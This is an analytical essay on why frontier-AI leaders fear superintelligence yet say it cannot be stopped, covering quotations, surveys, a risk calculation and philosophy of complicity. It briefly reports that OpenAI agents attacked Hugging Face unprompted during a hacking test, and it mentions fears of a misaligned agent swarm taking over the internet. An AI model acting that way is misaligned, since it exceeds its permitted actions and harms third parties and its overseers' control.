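# Why the fear of advanced AI coexists with the belief that its development cannot be stopped

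## Who fears advanced AI and says it cannot be stopped?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that write, program, reason and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable of these models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many of their leaders and staff think superintelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Many of these same people also say that someone will build advanced AI whatever any given person, company or state decides (the inevitability claim).

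Much of the fear concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do not yet know how to do this reliably, and recursive self-improvement could leave them little time to learn. In that process, AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same work faster.

Public debate tends to conflate three proposals for frontier AI development: stopping it permanently, pausing it temporarily, and pacing it, which means limiting its speed while it continues. A person can think that stopping is hopeless but pacing is feasible, as the head of Anthropic has since September 2026.

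### The two beliefs in their holders' words

Sam Altman wrote about his fear of advanced AI before he had an AI company. In early 2015, as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published a two-part blog post on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he described it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine might wipe out humans while pursuing some goal, because most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. It would need no malice, just as people bear no ill will toward the bacteria they wash off their hands. Altman thought it very likely that someone would develop such a machine at some point, and possible that humanity would not survive it.

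Altman proposed regulation in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He asked every government to monitor what companies could do and to consider requiring human intervention at each round of self-improvement. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". So he assumed the technology would arrive, but treated how fast it came and who built it first as open questions. He thanked Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, for reading drafts. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and in December the two announced OpenAI.

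OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, expresses both beliefs. They cite "the possibility of existential risk", a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, but say OpenAI is building the technology because they expect it to lead to a much better world. They also believe that trying to prevent superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since it promises enormous benefits, gets cheaper to build each year, attracts more and more builders, and lies on the path that technology is already following. They conclude that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. Yet they also suggest an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capability at the frontier, so they treated the pace of development as governable even though they thought a stop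 was not.

The best-known public statement of the fear came eight days later, on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement's brevity let many people sign it, and it committed them to very little. A signatory could want to stop AI development, control its pace, or build AI as fast as they carefully could.

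Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. He consoled himself that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. His claim is weaker than OpenAI's. He was talking about misuse and his own past work, and neither remark rules out governments halting the companies.

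Some of the speakers estimate the odds of disaster. ControlAI, a campaign group that collects dated quotations and selects alarming ones, quotes Amodei in October 2023 as putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Neither phrase means extinction, and his published worries include terrorism, dictatorship and economic upheaval as well as loss of control. When asked in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, Altman answered "Yes". In 2024 Hinton put the existential risk above 50 per cent, without giving a time period. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that in September 2026 he called a 10 per cent chance of human extinction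 within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. These numbers refer to different events over different spans of time, so they cannot show whether anyone has grown more or less afraid.

Staff speak more bluntly than executives. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic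 researcher's human extinction warning*. Coxon insisted that these warnings were not marketing, a charge critics often make. He also described the belief that development cannot be stopped, saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first".

### How far researchers share the fear

People who resign in public, or whom a campaign group quotes, are a poor sample of a profession. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has run a broader survey series since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, with answers collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The organisation received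 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The central question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. In the latest round, the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, up from 16.2. When AI Impacts pooled three variants of the question (1,489 respondents), 51 per cent gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave it at least a 25 per cent chance. The wording includes outcomes in which people survive without power over their future, so someone who answered 10 per cent may think extinction is less likely than that.

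These figures may not represent the whole field, because nine in ten of those invited did not respond. AI Impacts thinks that it probably under-sampled staff of the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to, and the answers predate the developments of 2025 and 2026. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about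 the existential threat of AI?*. Both results can be right, because a researcher may put the risk at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still worry more about disinformation from day to day. The AI Impacts survey supports the claim that about half of its respondents do not dismiss the danger, but it does not show that half of the field is afraid.

Despite the fear, researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the higher share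 in the newer one does not by itself prove that researchers changed their minds, though they had reasons to in 2026.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei has set out both beliefs at greater length than any other head of a frontier company, and he revised one of them within the year. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, discusses "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought it might be only one or two years away. He rejected the idea that catastrophe is inevitable and called humanity's odds good if it acts decisively and carefully. He also wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing" the technology was "fundamentally untenable".

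He did allow for "a slight moderation", which would mainly slow autocracies. Democratic countries would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, setting them back by a few years. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build more carefully and still finish first.

By September, however, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry. The other was that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree to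 limit the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It restated the inevitability claim more narrowly, saying that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". In January, Amodei had said that neither "stopping" nor "substantially slowing" could happen. By November he no longer said this of slowing, which had become his policy.

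Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" from pacing, which by his own January estimate could double the time left before powerful AI. That is hard to call slight, though one could see pacing as only a stronger form of moderation, since he promises that progress "will still seem fast". Both of his reasons for the change concern the danger, and neither is that companies or governments find it easier to agree than they did in January. He also explains that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. This suggests that his earlier verdict on slowing partly reflected how little he expected to gain from it.

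Amodei supports the November sentence by saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. These are mostly reasons why a stop would be bad, and only the first hints at why it could not happen. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe safe AI impossible, "we would stop". Since Anthropic, at least, can stop, he must mean that a stop by everybody is infeasible.

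### Four meanings of "cannot be stopped"

The phrase covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Some speakers mean that the technology is bound to appear. Amodei wrote in January that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", because the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges from data and computation. Relevant evidence includes the history of invention, especially any technology that people knew how to make but left unmade for decades, and the number of companies that manage to follow the supposedly simple recipe. The claim also leaves the timing open. Altman's "at some point" in 2015 is compatible with a delay of a century, which would matter a great deal to people who fear they have a few years.

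A more modest claim is that no single actor can stop AI development. As Amodei put it, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." One can test this by measuring how far the closest rivals lag behind the leading company, and by observing what rivals do when a company holds back. The pauses of 2026 provide some cases. Many people who want to stop AI fully accept this claim, which is why they want a treaty.

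Another argument is that no agreement could be reached or enforced. Amodei saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" in January and could not see how democracies would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called binding international agreements in general "more unrealistic than ever" in Pillay's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, an April 2025 article. Whether an agreement is possible depends partly on whether inspectors could detect the training of a large model from its compute, meaning the chips and data centres it needs. OpenAI thought in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", in the same text where it despaired of stopping development. An agreement also depends on what Washington and Beijing will be willing to sign.

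The remaining claim is that people could stop AI but should not. Amodei's word "undesirable" expresses the second half, though he would not accept the first. This claim becomes his fallback if the argument that stopping is infeasible fails. It depends partly on how large the benefits are, whether careful development lowers the risk, and who would lead if the present leaders withdrew. Anyone who relies on it is choosing not to stop AI and has to defend that choice. In January Amodei moved through the first three claims in five sentences, and a reader can easily conclude that the simplicity of the recipe proves something about treaties.

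### People who hold only one of the beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fear AI more than almost anyone and want governments to stop it. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be ready to destroy data centres that break an international limit on compute, a proposal that makes sense only if force can work. Malo Bourgon leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed whether chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could delay advanced AI, and whether the belief that it cannot be stopped is part of the danger.

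Some people from the companies also fear advanced AI and think it cannot be stopped. Geoffrey Irving, however, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss but thinks that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could simply stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, falls in between. In June 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he expected humanity to unite against the danger if it proved to be high.

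Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), said in 2023 that "we should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is similarly calm about the outcome. He has argued that if humanity went extinct and AIs took its place, it would be bad for existing people but would "not be a total moral catastrophe", since moral value would continue in artificial minds.

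Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, appears neither to fear advanced AI nor to believe it cannot be stopped. He said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level generality. In 2025 he expected the law to be the biggest limit on the power of future systems, and thought the courts might prevent their deployment.

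## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

A person who fears advanced AI but expects others to build it regardless has a ready reason to join them. If another company would do the same work anyway, abstaining changes nothing. Taken alone, this replaceability argument shows at most that building does no additional harm. The heads of frontier companies usually go further and claim that they do some good by taking part. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

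1. Advanced AI is dangerous.
2. Someone will build it, whatever careful people decide.
3. A careful builder makes the outcome safer.
4. So careful people should build it.

Fear becomes a reason to build here, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who builds it.

### From Altman's email to the "race to the top"

Altman made most of this argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what start-ups pay.

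Altman's remedy concerned who would own AI, which also worried Musk. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which Musk said that DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that Hassabis could use AI to create a dictatorship. A nonprofit might well be a better owner than Google, but its AI would be no easier to control, so the argument about ownership does not settle whether a new builder lowers the risk of extinction.

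By June, Altman and Musk planned to start a lab whose mission, The Decoder reports, was to create the first general AI. Altman was also preparing a letter on regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding the letter back until the lab was under way, when he suspected more people would support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman may have been right that a working lab would lend the letter weight, but the delay also meant adding a competitor to the field before asking anyone to constrain it.

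Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a fuller case for building, arguing that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need such models to prove it. This argument would give someone a reason to build a frontier model even if nobody else were about to, though a much weaker one, since there would be less danger to study.

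Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety's sake could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so it must not be built. In that case, Anthropic said, it would sound the alarm. But it also said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible therefore depends on evidence that could arrive too late.

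Anthropic restated the premise about other builders in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its AI model Claude to have. Business Today (2026) reported in January that Anthropic believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals. The feared rival had also changed since 2015. According to Pillay, Amodei told an interviewer in April 2025 that building too fast risked losing control of AI, while building too slowly meant that "the authoritarian countries could win".

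In November 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", meaning that a company can show that responsible practices are workable and then use competition to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its practices attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to match them, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei explicitly does not mean a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

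He also admits to "a real tension". The race to the top works better for a leading company, because it has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The strategy can therefore make rivals hurry as well as take more care.

### How much hurry the argument can bear

A worked example shows how these two effects trade off. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that if careful people stay out, others build advanced AI and run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a careful company enters, it has a 30 per cent chance of leading, and when it leads the risk is 10 per cent. In the other 70 per cent of cases someone else leads, but with one more rival to beat, and may skip safety tests to stay ahead. Call the risk in those cases *r*. Entry lowers the total risk only if

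0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × *r* < 0.20

which means that *r* must stay below (0.20 − 0.03) / 0.7, or about 24.3 per cent.

If competition raises the others' risk from 20 to 22 per cent, the total risk is 18.4 per cent and the careful company has made the world safer. If it raises their risk to 27 per cent, the total is 21.9 per cent and the company should have stayed out. The careful company halves the risk when it leads, but the others lead more often, so a rise of little more than four percentage points in their risk cancels the benefit.

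The more likely a careful company is to lead, the more its entry can raise its rivals' risk before doing harm. Their risk could rise to 30 per cent if the company had a 50 per cent chance of leading, but only to 21.1 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance. A company that accepts the argument therefore has a reason to try hard to lead, but doing so is also what is most likely to make its rivals hurry. The company may have to hurry too. If competition pushes its own risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the limit on its rivals' risk in the original example falls from 24.3 to 22.1 per cent.

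The example also assumes that others are certain to build. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that nobody builds advanced AI when the careful people refuse, staying out carries a risk of 18 per cent. The limit for *r* then drops to 21.4 per cent, so even a modest doubt about inevitability removes most of the slack.

The race to the top could instead push *r* down. If rivals copy enough of the careful company's practices to bring their risk to 18 per cent despite the added competition, the total falls to 15.6 per cent. The company could then do good without ever leading, and Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent from behind. But these calculations leave out the value of time. A company that leaves the total risk unchanged but brings the danger forward by two years still gives people two fewer years to prepare.

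### Did careful companies speed up the race or make it safer?

Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic, so nobody knows the real value of *r*. But there is evidence about both effects.

People who worried about safety helped start the present era of AI. Anthropic says several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI becomes predictably more capable when developers enlarge models and train them on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern one of its size. So OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as an alternative to Google, produced a major advance, and some of the people responsible then left and founded another competitor.

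Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up a head start so as not to hurry others, but it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. This shows that such restraint can be short-lived once rivals catch up.

Critics think that Anthropic later abandoned this caution. A summary in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change* presents one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Giving that impression is not as strong as making a promise,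 and Anthropic had written in 2023 that careful researchers must not fall far behind the frontier. Still, anyone who supported the company because they expected it to follow other developers was supporting a different strategy from the one it adopted. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* called the company's worldview cogent but asked how likely the plan was to accelerate the race and how bad that would be.

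Haste can damage safety work. Toner told Pillay that on several occasions companies had forced AI teams to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor. Any serious competitor adds to that pressure, whatever its motives, though Toner did not say that careful companies had caused these lapses. In September 2026 Amodei acknowledged that the recursive self-improvement he feared was starting at Anthropic too.

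The evidence that Anthropic raises standards at other companies comes mostly from Amodei. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for staff, but Amodei benefits if people believe it, and he doesn't name the practices or say how many companies adopted them.

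Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom Amodei wants inside AI companies, are a case that is easier to check. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September and has since begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The practice seems to have spread from one company towards the others within weeks, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to Anthropic's example, because the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had already given everyone a reason to want closer supervision. The adoption of embedded evaluators also doesn't show how much they lower the risk.

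The race to the top was also supposed to produce better rules. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the measures Anthropic and others had been advocating, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

The acceleration is better documented than the improvement in rivals' safety. Amodei concedes the acceleration against his interest, and the founders' early research is on record. The acceleration may have been small, and Anthropic's safety research may prove very valuable, so this evidence does not prove that Anthropic made the world more dangerous. The premise that a careful builder makes things safer is therefore a bet, and the people making it profit even if they are wrong about safety, provided they are right about the technology.

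### When is being replaceable an excuse?

The arithmetic assumes that only outcomes matter. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who joins a chemical and biological weapons programme. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover pointed out that this excuse would cover almost any wicked job, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he also thought it would be very hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute the excuse.

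Glover first distinguished making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

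The principle applies to some AI work but not all. If each company's research brings superintelligence a few weeks closer, the companies' contributions add up, like those of the bandits. But if an engineer takes a job that an equally able applicant would otherwise have filled, the same work gets done either way, as with the weapons scientist.

In cases like the scientist's, Glover considered the side effects of refusing. Someone who refuses the job can do something more useful, which the other applicants may not plan to do. A refusal on principle can also affect what colleagues think of the work, while an unsuccessful applicant will probably just complain about the lack of jobs. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought these effects usually give good reason to refuse, but he allowed for exceptions, such as an obscure scientist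 with a large family and little hope of other work, whose case he contrasted with a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

Glover also saw that the argument could be dangerous if many people used it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. For that reason, Glover was willing to consider keeping some moral reasoning private. Company heads have instead published the replaceability argument in essays and corporate documents, where any rival who considers himself the careful one can adopt it.

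The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that judging an act only by its consequences misses something, even when the consequences are weighed correctly. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. George could therefore do some good by taking the job and working less eagerly, which is very close to the case for a careful AI company.

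On a utilitarian view, which judges acts by how much they add to overall happiness, George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed, because he thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans make that the better option, other people end up deciding what he does. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

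But Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and soldiers will kill all twenty if he refuses. Williams thought the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. People convinced that a careful AI company would greatly reduce the chance of extinction may see themselves as Jim. Their case is weaker than his, though, because they can't be as sure what will happen if they refuse, and building AI may spur on their rivals in a way that Jim's shot doesn't spur on the soldiers.

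Glover replied to Williams that avoiding involvement in wrongdoing can be self-indulgent when others suffer for it. He also thought we easily confuse admiring a person's character with agreeing that they acted rightly. His reply counts against people who would refuse to build AI purely to avoid being involved, but less against those who expect their refusal to influence others or to avoid speeding up the race, since their reasons are about consequences.

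Williams's objection fits an AI company employee who believes that nobody should build superintelligence but helps to build it anyway. It fits Amodei less well, because he wants the benefits of AI and believes that people can build it safely, so he is not acting against a deep commitment as George would be. His justification therefore depends on his claims about safety being true, and he cannot replace them with an appeal to other people's recklessness.

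The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can excuse himself by saying that the other would have killed the victim anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, which the New Statesman recounts, each of a thousand torturers increases the pain of the same thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Similarly, each AI company might truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, while together they create a danger that none of them would face if they all stopped.

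Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he described as very rough, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. On this later view, a company must again ask what difference its own choice makes. Even the earlier view, which gives the companies a strong reason to stop together, does not settle what a single company should do when the rest refuse.

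"Someone else will build it" is the strongest excuse when a substitute is certain to appear and would work just as soon and just as carefully, and when nobody would notice the refusal. All these conditions may hold for a junior engineer at a large AI company, but few hold for the founder of a frontier company. Amodei has said that others would build AI "nearly as fast" if one company did not, but since September he has treated gaining even an extra year or two as worth slowing the whole industry. If time is that valuable, a gap of several months between a company and its substitute also matters.

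The idea of a "race to the top" further weakens the excuse that someone else will build it. Amodei believes that rivals copy Anthropic because job candidates, customers and reporters notice what it does. People with that much influence as builders would presumably have had some influence by publicly refusing to build, though perhaps less, because a company with no product puts little commercial pressure on its rivals. It is therefore hard to claim both that joining the industry changes everyone's behaviour and that refusing to join would have changed nothing.

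### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Hinton used the replaceability argument without claiming to have made AI safer, so his case is a useful test of the argument. In a 2023 New York Times interview, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He called this an excuse and a consolation, but did not claim that it justified what he had done.

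Hinton was probably right that somebody else would have got there eventually. But he was a pioneer, so that person would probably have got there later. If his work brought modern AI forward by several years, people could have used those years to prepare for the dangers he now describes. The "bad actors" whose misuse of AI worries him could also excuse themselves by saying that another would have done the same.

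Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which illustrates Glover's point about the side effects of refusing. Google could replace him as a researcher, but a famous pioneer who warns the public about his own field is much harder to replace.

Hinton may have a better defence than the one he gave. In his 1988 draft, Parfit distinguishes, roughly, between whether an act is right given what it actually leads to and whether it is right given what the person had reason to believe at the time. If Hinton had no good reason to expect these dangers while he did his most important work, that excuses him far more than the existence of other researchers does. People who join a frontier company today cannot use this defence, because they have read the warnings, often from its own chief executive.

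## Is a technology bound to be built once it is possible?

The excuse that somebody else will build AI rests on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course of its own, which society adapts to more than it chooses. If this is true, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic matter little, because others would have built the same technology in their place.

Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss each other. Allan Dafoe, who studied the idea as an academic, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he said on a podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that his old department had treated it as a straw man that nobody seriously held. Dafoe thinks that was a mistake, and one can put together a serious version of the view from his work and a few other people's.

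### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argues that even if nobody funds a line of research, better instruments and understanding keep making it easier, until a tiny effort succeeds or people reach the same capability by another route.

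Bostrom pointed out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work ever produces it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though they continue the rest of science. Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence for good without ending research altogether is hoping for the second kind of exception.

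Some evidence for inevitability comes from the history of invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. This suggests that once a culture has what an invention requires, it matters little which individuals it has. Robert Merton, a later sociologist, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once needed explaining.

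Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, take this further in *The future of AI is already written*. They quote Merton and add more cases. An American and a Frenchman found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, had irrigation, money, a bureaucracy and a standing army much as the Spanish did. They conclude that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. They compare technological development to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They are concerned with AI that replaces human workers entirely, but their argument would also cover superintelligence.

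Dafoe proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition drives societies to adopt new technologies. An old saying among historians is that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Leaders can foresee this loss, so they can adopt the technology before it happens.

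This lets Dafoe agree with much of what his critics observe. Historians who study one invention in detail see people arguing, making choices and trying approaches that fail. Dafoe accepts that these choices are real, but argues that competition filters them over centuries. In one of his examples, Britain relied on local power stations for decades, in keeping with its preference for local control. It switched to a national system around the Second World War, when the disadvantages of doing without one became too great.

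Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did largely without firearms for about two hundred years. Many historians think this is overstated, since Japanese farmers and lords kept matchlock guns throughout. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had adopted the industrial technology of the West. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states in general adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others.

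Amodei's point about the simple recipe adds to the case that AI in particular is bound to be built. If he is right, building it requires no rare insight that a careful group could keep to itself. Several companies in the United States and China have since followed the recipe with considerable success, which supports his point.

### Why "eventually" does not mean "soon"

These arguments best support the claim that someone, somewhere, will eventually build the technology, but the companies' case depends on a claim about what they themselves will do in the next few years.

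A technology can be almost certain to be built eventually without being likely soon. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there is a fixed chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence. If the chance is 20 per cent, the probability that somebody builds it within ten years is 89 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent, the probability is only 18 per cent within ten years, but 98 per cent within two hundred. Superintelligence is practically inevitable in both cases, but most people alive today would have to live with it in the first and might well die of old age before it arrived in the second. A policy that cut the yearly chance from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would be an enormous success for people who fear AI, and Bostrom's conjecture gives no reason to think such a policy impossible. He says that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner.

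Barnett and colleagues accept this too. They write that banning a technology will "only delay the inevitable", and that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They also want it soon, because it could bring cures that extend the lives of billions of people now living. But if it matters to those people whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty, a forty-year delay is a large effect, and "only" is the wrong word. They are really arguing that delay would be bad. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist and so a fairly friendly reader, complained that they defend this part of their case in a paragraph and a half of possibilities, without evidence.

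The timing in their Aztec example also counts against their argument. Cortés arrived with steel, guns and ocean-going ships. The Aztecs smelted no iron, and Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but did not use wheeled vehicles. So two societies can converge on many of the same things and still be thousands of years apart on others, including the technologies that decide a war.

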